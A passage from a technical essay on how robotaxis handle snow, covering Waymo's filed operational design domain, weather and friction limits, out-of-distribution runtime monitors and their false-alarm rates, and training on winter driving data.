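$$\mu \ge \frac{v^2}{2gR}.$$

With $R$ = 75 m, the range assumed earlier for a lidar in snowfall, the minimum friction coefficient at 40 mph is about 0.22. A limit of 0.3 leaves about 20 m, or just over a second of driving, for the system to react. At 65 mph, the minimum rises to 0.57 before any allowance for reaction time, so city streets and freeways need different friction limits. OpenODD can express limits that depend on each other. One of ASAM's examples normally allows 80 km/h but only 40 km/h in heavy fog.

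A car usually can't measure the road's friction until it brakes, but the company has to apply the limit before the car sets off. If the company keeps the car in the depot whenever friction is unknown, the car may never drive, but if it lets the car go anyway, the limit has no effect. Temperature is a practical substitute. A temperature limit rules out some cold, dry mornings when the road has plenty of grip. It can also let a car drive onto ice, because a bridge often freezes before the street leading to it, and a car that measures 3 °C on the street may be only two minutes from the bridge.

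Weather data from outside the car also has gaps. Rain can vary over tens of metres, according to Khastgir, so a weather radar that averages over a larger area can show much less rain than is falling on the car. There is no obvious reason to expect snow to be more even. The scope of BSI's newer guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time, but doesn't list snowfall among them.

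### Waymo's limit in California

The ODD that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed in California in August 2026 contains no weather thresholds. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* covers all road types, speed limits and hours of the day. It includes all rain, fog and "other conditions", but does not currently allow driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". The California Department of Motor Vehicles most recently approved this ODD in November 2025, with the same weather wording as in an application it approved that March.

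The exclusion covers snow on the road but not falling snow. Under a literal reading, heavy snowfall that melts on warm asphalt is one of the "other conditions" inside the ODD, although it can still fill a lidar scan with clutter. The exclusion also doesn't define a threshold for "widespread". A 50-metre sheet of ice on one overpass is not widespread, but it is long enough to cause a crash. The exclusion applies only to driverless operation, so Waymo can still send cars into snow with a trained driver at the wheel to collect recordings.

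These gaps matter less if Waymo applies stricter limits day to day, which it reserves the right to do. It may change the operating parameters of some or all of its cars, for example at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. The filed ODD is therefore an outer boundary. The company could stop driverless trips as soon as snow starts falling, and the filing would not show it.

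That flexibility improves safety because Waymo can tighten its limits within minutes when a storm changes course, but it makes the filing less useful to others. AVSC, an industry consortium, recommends in its best practice for describing an ODD that manufacturers be specific enough to meet the needs of regulators and road operators. A city's road department can't tell from Waymo's wording when the robotaxis will leave the streets it has to plough. But a published limit such as 5 mm of snow would suggest that snow can be measured more precisely than it can.

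Waymo also says its automated driving system tends to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. If the car meets conditions outside its current operating parameters, Waymo intends the system to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

### Keeping the cars inside the limit

A geofence limits where the car may drive. The software stores a boundary on its map and does not plan routes across it. This works well because the car can nearly always identify which street it is on, even when it can no longer identify its lane.

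Geofences handle weather only indirectly, by leaving out places where bad weather is most dangerous. Koopman and Fratrik's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, a blog version of part of their paper, gives the example of Canton Avenue, a very steep street in Pittsburgh. Its upper half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. A geofence with a four-mile radius around downtown would include it. Under ISO 34503, everything inside a permitted zone is part of the ODD unless the maker explicitly excludes it, so the maker has to know about Canton Avenue to keep it out of the ODD.

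Weather limits depend on forecasts and dispatch rules. ISO calls for monitoring that can predict when a car will reach the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD), with enough time to respond. A company could therefore allow a trip to start only if the forecast stays within the limits until the car is back in its depot. With a 25-minute ride, a 20-minute drive to the depot and a 15-minute margin, the company would refuse any trip starting less than an hour before snow is expected. It could also ban routes over bridges when the temperature is near freezing, or lower the maximum speed.

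If the forecast worsens suddenly, the company can pause the whole fleet, as operators have done in bad weather. It stops accepting rides and sends the cars to depots or parking places. A car already in the snow needs its own monitor to detect the problem and a safe place to stop. Stopping in the lane is a poor option on ice, because the drivers behind may not be able to stop in time.

Suppose forecasts and staff catch 95% of snow days in time to keep the cars off the road. In a city with one snow day every ten years, the fleet would be caught in snow about once in 200 years. A company that operates in twenty such cities should expect this about once in ten years. When it happens, every car on the road in that city meets snow at the same time, whereas a broken sensor usually affects only one car. Even so, the restriction greatly reduces encounters with snow for very little money.

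### Conditions that nobody listed

All of these measures cover snow because it is on the list of conditions to consider. Koopman and Fratrik's main objection is that such a list will always leave something out. They compiled their own list of what a developer should consider, drawing on experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects, and call it "almost certainly incomplete".

Koopman and Fratrik's list is much more detailed than "roads, speeds and weather". For the ODD alone, it includes the slope and friction of the road, icing, electromagnetic interference, the age of the map, blue stop signs and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. They add three lists covering the objects and events a car must respond to, its manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations. The events include people reserving parking spaces with chairs. The faults include ice and salt spray on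 the sensors, but dried brine is not on any of the lists.

The entries can also occur together. A car may be able to handle a snowy road, a pedestrian walking in the road, a left turn or a salt-covered camera, but handling all four at once is a different problem, and the combination is common after a storm if the pavements are still buried. Koopman and Fratrik write that developers must in general address every combination, either by showing that the car can handle it or by declaring it out of bounds. Their four lists have 8, 17, 4 and 21 bullet points. Taking one bullet point from each list gives 11,424 combinations, and most of the bullet points contain several items.

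Koopman and Fratrik argue that developers can't dismiss most of these combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet, unlikely things happen frequently to some vehicle. If a combination occurs once in ten million miles and a fleet drives two million miles a week, the fleet will encounter it about every five weeks.

The paper doesn't show or claim that restricting the ODD is useless. A shared list of hazards helps with unknown knowns, since a team in Phoenix could learn about icing from it without losing a car, but it can't help with a hazard that nobody has listed.

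### Listing what is permitted instead

The maker can list the conditions in which the car may drive and bar everything else. ASAM calls this a restrictive operational design domain (ODD) and recommends it as the overall setting. A permissive ODD instead lists the barred conditions and allows the rest.

In a passage that ASAM quotes, Connected Places Catapult argues for a restrictive ODD because the real world may contain conditions that the taxonomy lacks. A restrictive ODD clearly excludes these conditions, since nobody is likely to have designed the system specifically for something unforeseen, while a permissive ODD leaves it unclear whether the car may drive in them.

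Permissive and restrictive ODDs also differ in what happens when the taxonomy grows. PAS 1883 did not list snowbanks as a type of road edge in 2020, but the 2023 ISO list includes them. If a maker wrote a permissive ODD using the older list and then updated its software to the newer one, ASAM's rules would make snowbanks permitted road edges without any testing. Under a restrictive ODD, they would stay barred until someone added them.

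By this measure, Waymo's California filing is restrictive about geography, allowing the cars to drive only in the area on the map. It is permissive about weather, excluding only widespread snow and ice on the road, so the cars may drive in wildfire smoke, hail and volcanic ash unless Waymo's internal limits forbid it.

A strict list of permitted conditions would be safer, but it would not solve the brine problem. Suppose the warm-city company allows its car to drive only on dry asphalt, in daylight, without rain or snow, and when the road surface is above 2 °C. A road with dried brine can meet all these conditions, so the car would be allowed to drive there and could follow a streak out of its lane.

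The company could also require a road free of "surface contamination", for which PAS 1883 gives leaves, oil, mud and rocks as examples. Dried brine would arguably count, so the written ODD would bar the car from that road. But the car's software has already classified the streak as paint, so unless a person or another sensor detects the brine, the car will drive on in breach of its ODD.

Finer categories don't solve this problem. A list that permits "pedestrians" includes the pedestrian in a reflective costume from Madala and Do's example, but if it permits only pedestrians in certain clothes, the car has to stop whenever someone wears an unlisted coat. Almost every street scene contains something that nobody has listed, so a list detailed enough to exclude every surprise would also rule out ordinary traffic.

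Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, trace the problem to the categories used to define an ODD. People write an ODD in terms such as "fog" and "urban road", but a learned model works on arrays of numbers and may divide the world differently. For example, the object detector YOLO v5 labelled a mural on a building as a bus, though any reasonable urban ODD includes buildings with murals. Conversely, fog that is difficult for a person may not be as difficult for a model.

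Ryan and McDermid conclude that relying too heavily on the human description creates false confidence. They want engineers to probe the trained model to find out where it works, and then design protections for the gaps. They are unsure how feasible this is, and their short position paper reports no experiments. The lidar tests described earlier support their point, because the difficulty of conditions labeled "snow" varied greatly from model to model.

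There is still a good case for keeping an unprepared car out of snow. People can name snow, forecast it and see it before sending the car out, and keeping the car parked avoids the danger whatever its model has learned. Brine and murals are different because they occur within conditions that every sensible ODD permits.

### Adding probabilities to the list

An ordinary ODD also leaves out how often each condition occurs. In 2019, Koopman and Fratrik asked for expected frequencies, and ASAM wants OpenODD to allow optional statements about probability. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) works out a full method, using automatic trains as the example. Trains are simpler than cars because only the area close to the track matters.

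The method starts from a taxonomy that divides all situations into classes, such as "snowfall, night, tight curve". Assigning a probability to every combination by hand would be unmanageable, so engineers supply the probability of each category separately and describe the links between categories as functions, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then computes the probabilities of the combinations, and testers draw test cases in those proportions.

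Wiesbrock uses the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show why the proportions matter. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. With the numbers reversed, the result is 86%. Weighting the results by the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4, gives 90.7%.

However, testing in realistic proportions can hide failures in snow. In the warm city, it snows on about 0.027% of days. Suppose the company requires a failure rate below 0.1%, and its car fails every test in snow but no others. If snow makes up 0.027% of the tests, the car easily meets the target. To demonstrate that target with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. If it draws those tests in proportion to the city's weather, there is a 44% chance that none of them includes snow. The company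 would have to test snow separately or exclude it. It can still use the probabilities to make that decision, since they show how little service it would lose by excluding snow.

The method also needs a rule for how finely to divide the classes. Wiesbrock proposes dividing them until the system is about equally likely to fail on any sample within a class. "Dry, clear morning" breaks this rule if some of those mornings have brine on the road, but the engineers won't know to split the class. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly carry out this refinement systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is still better than none. This argument is reasonable for estimating an average failure rate, but not for finding hazards that nobody has listed.

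## Making the car detect conditions it was not trained for

Written limits will always miss something, such as dried brine on a clear morning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft landing systems, points out that engineers mostly use learned models because they can't fully specify the conditions in which the system will operate.

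The best argument for run-time monitors is that they observe the actual road, so they don't depend on a forecast or on anyone's foresight. A monitor also has an easier task than the driving software. It doesn't have to identify the pale streaks that brine leaves on the road, only detect that they differ from the lane lines in the training data. Unlike a written limit, a monitor that can do this lets the car slow down or call a remote assistant on the first morning that brine appears, before anyone at the company has heard of it.

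### Listed conditions and unlisted ones

A monitor can check the attributes listed in the operational design domain (ODD), such as the car's speed, whether it is snowing, or whether the road is slippery. It can also compare inputs with the training data to find out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are those unlike the training data, whether or not anyone has a name for them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* classes both as ODD monitoring.

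Each kind of detector catches cases that the other misses. If the training data include snow but the car's operational design domain excludes it, an out-of-distribution detector would not flag the snow, because it resembles the training data. A snow detector would flag it but would miss brine on the road.

An OOD alarm also gives the planner less information than a specific warning such as "packed snow ahead", which means the car should brake early. Hodge and colleagues include blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of shifted inputs, and an OOD detector might give the same alarm for any of these as for a snowstorm.

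Both kinds of monitor must keep working in the conditions they are meant to detect. For example, a camera-based snow detector is useless once slush covers the camera.

### Is it snowing, and is the road slippery?

Wheel slip reveals friction too late, so researchers have tried to recognise slippery surfaces from a distance. If a car doing 40 mph on dry asphalt recognises snow 40 m ahead, it has almost a second to react and can still stop before reaching it. Subramanian and Büker (2024) reviewed this research in *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods*, as part of a wider study of ODD monitors.

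Subramanian and Büker write that a camera image can't give the exact friction coefficient. Most systems therefore sort images into classes, such as "wet" or "packed snow", and some then assign each class an approximate friction value. The table shows some winter results from their review. Accuracy is the share of images the system classified correctly, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

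| Data | Conditions to distinguish | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 69 images, Sweden, 1998 | Dry, wet, tracks, snow, ice | 52% accuracy |
| 28,000 images from cameras in vehicles | Bare, partly snow-covered, fully snow-covered, unrecognisable | 99.41% accuracy at best |
| 5,061 images from well-known driving datasets | Dry, wet, partly snow, melted snow, packed snow, slush | 86.53% accuracy at best |
| RoadSAW and RoadSC: 720,000 road patches and 90,759 snow images | Road material, wetness and three degrees of snow cover | 70.92% F1 |

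The scores come from different datasets and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest, however, that distinguishing bare roads from snow-covered ones is much easier than grading the snow. But a friction limit depends on that grading, since slush, fresh snow and packed snow can differ a lot in grip.

A network can also score well by relying on the wrong evidence. One network in the review correctly classified 97.36% of its images as dry, wet, slushy or snowy/icy, partly by using the sky and the surroundings. Those cues would mislead it on a frozen bridge under a blue sky, where a warning is especially important. In another study, a black ice detector scored 92.5% in clear weather but 54.6% in fog.

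Training a separate detector for every attribute in an ODD would take enormous effort. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose vision-language models, which take both images and text, could detect these attributes without being trained for the task. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including 12 weather conditions, and asked each model to identify the concepts in each image. They measured recall, the share of images for which the model named the right concept.

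The wording of the request strongly affected GPT-4o's recall. When the model received all 232 concepts as one list, its recall was 0.40. Dividing the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for road markings, raised it to 0.59, and adding detailed reasoning steps for each expert raised it to 0.73. The weather expert first had to decide whether there was any precipitation, then identify it, then judge its intensity. Asking the model to check its own answers made recall worse, at 0.36.

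On weather alone, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.77, GPT-4o 0.72, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.69 and the smaller Molmo-72B only 0.32. With 120 weather images, the top three differ by only about ten images, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. The study gives no separate score for snow. Its images show each concept clearly and mostly in daylight, which makes the test easier than a real drive.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve as a car's only ODD sensor. They think such a model would be more useful for checking routes in advance, when a person can catch its mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The best method is slow, because it needs about 24,000 tokens of instructions and five submissions of the same image.

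### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Several methods can compute the score, and they fail in different ways.

The simplest uses the classifier's own confidence, its **maximum softmax probability**:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. A low $s(x)$ triggers the alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the baseline for detecting such inputs, and this is the score they used. It costs almost nothing to compute, but the earlier classifier was 98% confident that a snowbank was a car, so this method would have let the snowbank through.

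The **energy score** uses the class scores behind these probabilities without discarding their overall size:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$. High energy triggers the alarm. The snowbank's scores of 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of about −6.0. If every score were 10 lower, the softmax probability would still be 98%, but the energy would rise to about +4.0. The energy score can therefore detect that the evidence for every class is weak. It doesn't help when an unfamiliar input produces large scores. Doubling the snowbank's scores lowers the energy to −12.0, which makes the snowbank seem more familiar.

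The **Mahalanobis distance** ignores the class scores and looks at the features, the numbers that the network computes just before them. Engineers run the training images through the network, then calculate the average feature vector $\mu_k$ for each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features $z$, the squared distance to the nearest class is

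$$D^2(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

The matrix makes a deviation count for more if the training images hardly varied in that direction. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an image 2 units from the average in the first feature scores 1, while an image 2 units from the average in the second scores 16. In the warm city, the brightness of a scene varies all day but the ground is almost never white, so white ground could score high if some feature responds to it. But if the network has learned to ignore the colour of the ground, snow may not change the features much.

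**Reconstruction error** relies on a network that compresses an image with an encoder $h$ and redraws it with a decoder $g$. The score is the average squared difference between the $n$ values in the original and those in the copy:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x - g(h(x))\rVert^2.$$

A network trained only on snow-free streets should redraw falling flakes badly. But a smooth white road is easy to redraw even without training on one, and the network may redraw a brine streak well because it was trained on so many similar-looking lane lines.

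**Ensemble disagreement** compares several models that have learned the same task. If model $m$ gives the class probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ models, a common score is

$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is high when a model's prediction is uncertain. Suppose one model gives a 99% probability that a snowbank is a car and another gives a 99% probability that it is background. Their average is 50/50, and the disagreement score is 0.64. If both models had given 50/50, as they might for an ambiguous image, the score would be 0 because their predictions would match. Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which the score cannot detect. For example, five lane detectors that have all learned to follow long pale stripes will all follow the brine, and their disagreement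 score will be low.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took their features from somewhere else. They used four vision foundation models, which have learned from huge and varied image collections, and fitted a statistical description to the features of the driving system's own training images. The simplest description scores a new image by its average similarity to the training images. A more elaborate one, a Gaussian mixture, covers the features with $K$ overlapping bell-shaped clusters and scores an image by

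$$\ln p(z) = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$. An image in a thinly covered part of the feature space gets a low score.

Using a foundation model's features seems well suited to detecting snow in a warm city. The foundation model has probably learned from many pictures of snow, so its features can represent snow even though the car's own model was not trained on it. Keser and colleagues found that foundation-model features combined with a density model detected out-of-distribution images better than existing methods across twelve real and synthetic datasets with unfamiliar objects, changed conditions or both.

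### Drawing the region around the data

Engineers can apply the same idea to measurable conditions, such as temperature and speed, and obtain an operating region without writing one by hand. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a smooth bump around each recorded set of conditions $x_i$:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right).$$

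The bumps combine into one affinity,

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and a new condition is inside the region if its affinity reaches a threshold $\zeta$. If two recorded conditions give a new one affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

An alternative is a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. It can include dangerous conditions that are missing from the data. Suppose a company has recordings of dry roads at −5 °C and wet roads at 15 °C. The hull also contains a damp road at 0 °C, which may be icy, even though the company has no data for it.

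Christensen and colleagues tested their method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. When they left one region out of the data, a convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in that region, while their method accepted 4.2%. But their method also wrongly rejected many valid conditions. With the threshold set to exclude about 10% of familiar data, the computed region covered only 59% of the valid test points for the system's vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings didn't reach large parts of the permitted range.

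They have not tested the method on cars, and it works only on variables that somebody chose to record. If the variables are temperature, rainfall and speed, a dry morning with brine on the road will look typical, because none of them measures brine.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of a fleet's 100,000 trips involve a condition the cars were not trained for, and that the monitor catches 95% of these trips and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

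| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel condition | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary trip | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, with the monitor still catching 95 of the 100 novel trips.

Standard benchmark scores can hide this problem. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It stays the same however rare novel inputs are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) considers another score, AUPRC, particularly informative when novel inputs are rare, because it accounts for how many alarms are real. But AUPRC depends on the mix of novel and ordinary inputs in the test. If the test contained 100 novel trips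 and 100 ordinary ones, the same monitor would look excellent, with 95 true alarms and 5 false ones.

Keser and colleagues also use FPR95, the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary images pass. That threshold still raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, this is 30 false alarms a minute, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from many images before it reacts.

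Subramanian and Büker describe a similar result for a monitor of laser-based localisation. In simulation, all of its "in ODD" classifications were correct, but only 23.54% of its "out of ODD" classifications were.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. If it stops every time, the fleet makes 4,995 needless stops, and Ünal and colleagues warn that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard. If a remote assistant instead spends one minute on each alarm, reviewing all 5,090 takes about 85 hours. That is about 0.25% of the fleet's driving time if trips last 20 minutes, which seems manageable. The car can also slow down while it waits for an answer. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on this kind of gradual response, in which a monitor detects that a limit is approaching and restricts the car before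 it becomes unsafe.

The calculation also treats each trip separately, which is too pessimistic for snow, because snow affects the whole fleet at once. With 200 cars out, the operator should expect about 10 false alarms on an ordinary morning and about 190 alarms in snow, a difference that is easy to see. Low sun might also set off many false alarms together, but a person could rule that out quickly. Counting alarms across the fleet doesn't help detect brine on a single street, because only a few cars pass it and their alarms look like the false ones.

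### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

A more basic objection is that novelty is the wrong thing to measure. The snowman on the lawn is unfamiliar but harmless, and the lidar detectors in Michigan found cars more reliably as snowfall increased. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should instead flag the inputs on which the model is wrong. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one, the model's scope is

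$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and a perfect monitor raises an alarm exactly when $x$ lies outside $D_f$. The scope belongs to one particular model. A snowy scan that MinkNet labels correctly may be outside the scope of a range-view model, even if both learned from the same clear-weather data.

Models also fail on inputs that look ordinary. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared two models that had learned the same task differently. Differences between their outputs on real driving data revealed systematic failures, most often in seemingly normal situations. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would presumably have missed many of these.

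The perfect monitor needs the true answer, $\Omega(x)$, and if the car had that, it wouldn't need the model. Any real monitor must use a proxy for error, and novelty is a reasonable one. When Keser and colleagues removed the images that their detector had flagged, a segmentation model performed noticeably better on the rest. The flagged images were therefore more likely to cause errors, although the detector used no information about the segmentation model. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) goes further and proposes defining "out-of-distribution" by whether engineers can rely on the model's predictions and uncertainty estimates.

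A monitor could also check the model's internal representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if that representation lacks the features the model has been shown to rely on. This could catch a confident but unfounded prediction from an image that looks valid. But if the lane detector relies on long pale stripes, the monitor might accept a brine streak, which has the same feature.

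None of these monitors responds to the danger itself. On packed snow, the car may slide into the truck even if its model labels every object correctly, so that $f(x) = \Omega(x)$ throughout. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, try to connect conditions to their consequences. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian.

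They start with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the accident down into the events that would cause it. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. For each event, they list the conditions that affect it. For example, snowfall affects whether the car detects an object, and a snow-covered surface affects whether braking works. They grade snowfall as light, moderate or heavy by visibility.

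They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts supply the first version of these tables. The network also takes in the detector's own uncertainty, which it gets by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. During the drive, the car enters the evidence $e$ that it has, such as heavy snow, and the network updates the probability of whatever it needs to know, $q$:

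$$P(q \mid e) = \frac{P(q, e)}{P(e)}.$$

A planner could use the result to respond differently to harmless and dangerous novelties. However, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have built only a proof of concept, and its output depends heavily on the tables. They also used an algorithm to refine the ODD's limits from simulated drives, and one of the resulting rules appears to be reversed. For fast driving in heavy rain, it accepts visibility below about 2.6 km and rejects anything clearer, at least if the units match those in the paper's table. Because the rules are readable, an engineer should be able to spot that mistake. The network still has no entry for brine because the fault tree doesn't include it.

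### Surprises unlike the ones in the test

Engineers can only test a monitor on novelties they already know about. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* reports that detection becomes more reliable when the detector learns from labelled examples. But a monitor trained on examples of fog and lost cargo may learn to recognise only those two things, rather than unfamiliar conditions in general.

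In an aviation test, Christensen and colleagues gave their method examples from the forbidden region, which cut its wrong acceptances there from 4.2% to 0.55%. They caution, however, that the adjustment guarantees nothing about unsafe regions missing from the examples.

The usual solution is to build the monitor from familiar data alone. Christensen and colleagues can set their threshold this way by holding back some familiar records, deciding what share they are willing to exclude by mistake, and choosing the threshold that excludes about that share. This needs no examples of novelty, so it can't favour one kind over another. But it limits only false alarms, and only if future ordinary conditions resemble the held-back ones. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of novel conditions. The developer still has to choose the features and the type of detector, and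 will probably pick whichever did best on known novelties.

A stricter test would leave whole categories of conditions out of the tuning. The company could tune its monitor on fog and rain and test it on snow, then tune it on snow and test it on fog. If the monitor detects each category it wasn't tuned on, the company has more reason to expect it to detect a new one, but no test of this kind can give a detection rate for conditions that nobody has listed.

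The company can also keep checking after launch. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) argue that manufacturers should keep monitoring and updating their safety arguments once vehicles are in service. Their worked example is a vehicle's response to leaving its ODD. For snow, the company could compare its monitor's alarms with weather-station records and count the snowfalls the monitor missed. Weather stations don't record brine on the road, so if the monitor misses brine, the company may find out only when a car leaves its lane.

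## Training and simulating until snow is familiar

A monitor that detects snow can slow the car, stop it or call for help, but it doesn't make the car better at driving in snow. A company that wants to carry passengers in Minneapolis in January needs a car that can drive in snow. Developers therefore add real or simulated snow to the training data until snow is no longer out-of-distribution (OOD).

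### The case for wider experience

A car in a warm city can learn about snow from data that other cars record elsewhere. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company builds one driving system for all its cities, so the same system that handles fog in San Francisco is meant to handle snow in Denver.

Someone who drives for fifty years in a city with one snow day every ten years gets about five days of practice in snow. A company with fleets in twenty such cities could record about two snow days a year, and one winter in Minneapolis would add weeks. Engineers can train a model on those recordings and install it in every car.

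Denver had a warm, dry winter while Waymo was testing there. Waymo told Denver7 that whatever one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet, and that its cars had encountered lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast that season (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*).

Some of this sharing is quick. In *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025), Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, says a car that hits a slippery patch sends the patch's location to the rest of the fleet. The next car can then slow down before it reaches the patch, even though it can't measure the friction from a distance. Improving a model takes much longer, because engineers have to collect recordings, then retrain, test and release the model. Neither process helps the first car that meets a new hazard, and a faulty update also reaches the whole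 fleet.

Keeping a fleet in its depot whenever it snows also prevents it from collecting recordings of snow for training. To get them, the company has to send some cars out with trained drivers at the wheel.

### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo collected snow data around Lake Tahoe in 2017 and had run similar tests there in 2012, when it was still a Google project, according to Fortune (2017). By late 2025, its regular snow sites were upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and California's Sierra Nevada. In March 2026, it released footage of its cars in wintry conditions in six cities, which Westword lists as Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York City, Philadelphia and Washington, D.C.

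For the winter of 2026–27, Waymo announced closed-course tests and heavy-snow data collection in Alaska. *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* (Herbert, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were in Fairbanks by mid-November. *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (Alaska News, 2026) notes that Fairbanks gets less snow than Buffalo, where Waymo tested in 2023–24, but the snow stays on the ground for about half the year, and the shortest day has under four hours of daylight. Waymo can therefore collect data there on old, packed snow in the dark, which a few stormy days in Buffalo might not provide.

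Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions in the air, on the road and along the roadside. The table lists Waymo's examples, the problems they cause and the remedies that seem most likely to help.

| Winter condition | Main problem for the car | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Falling snow | Lidar clutter, low contrast in camera images | Recordings or simulated flakes |
| Light dusting, or tyre tracks through snow | Partly hidden lane lines | Recordings of where people drive |
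| Slush | Dirty sensors, uneven grip | Wipers, heaters and traction sensing |
| Ice | Poor grip with little visible warning | Traction sensing and reports from other cars |
| Ploughed road with snowbanks | Narrower road than the map shows | Recordings and fresh maps |

Chen told Hawkins that snow often makes up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent. In October 2025, Waymo reported "tens of thousands of miles" in snow and over 100 million fully autonomous miles. Even 99,000 snowy miles would equal less than 0.1% of that total.

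A small share matters because training usually minimises an average error. If a share $q$ of the examples contains snow, the average is

$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{clear}} + q\,L_{\text{snow}}.$$

Suppose snow makes up a share $q$ = 0.5% of the training data, and the error is 0.10 in clear weather and 0.40 in snow. Halving the error in snow lowers the average error by 0.001. Cutting the clear-weather error from 0.10 to about 0.099 lowers it by the same amount, so training to minimize the average error gives little priority to snow.

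Engineers can correct for this by using each snowy example 20 times, which raises snow's share of training from 0.5% to about 9%, but repeating examples doesn't add new storms. Even 30,000 snowy miles could come from only 30 days of snow, if ten cars each drove five hours a day at an average of 20 mph. The number of different storms, roads and temperatures probably matters more than the mileage.

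Hardware can reduce how much the model has to learn. Waymo's cars have heaters for the sensors and tiny wipers for the rooftop lidar. On a snowy day, images from a clean camera are much closer to the clear-weather training data than images from one covered in slush. Cleaning doesn't remove flakes from the air, though, so they still clutter the lidar data.

For grip, the car combines what it detects ahead with what happens at its wheels. Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The cars measure traction under each wheel, according to Alaska News. A standard way to do this uses the slip ratio. If the car moves at speed $v$ and a wheel of radius $r$ turns at angular speed $\omega$, the slip ratio under braking is

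$$s = \frac{v-\omega r}{v}.$$

If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and a tyre's edge is moving at 9.5 m/s, the slip is 5%. A tyre with 5% slip brakes much harder on dry asphalt than on ice, so software can estimate the surface by comparing slip with deceleration. Measuring each wheel separately also shows when one side of the car is on ice and the other is on bare road, which can make the car pull sideways under braking.

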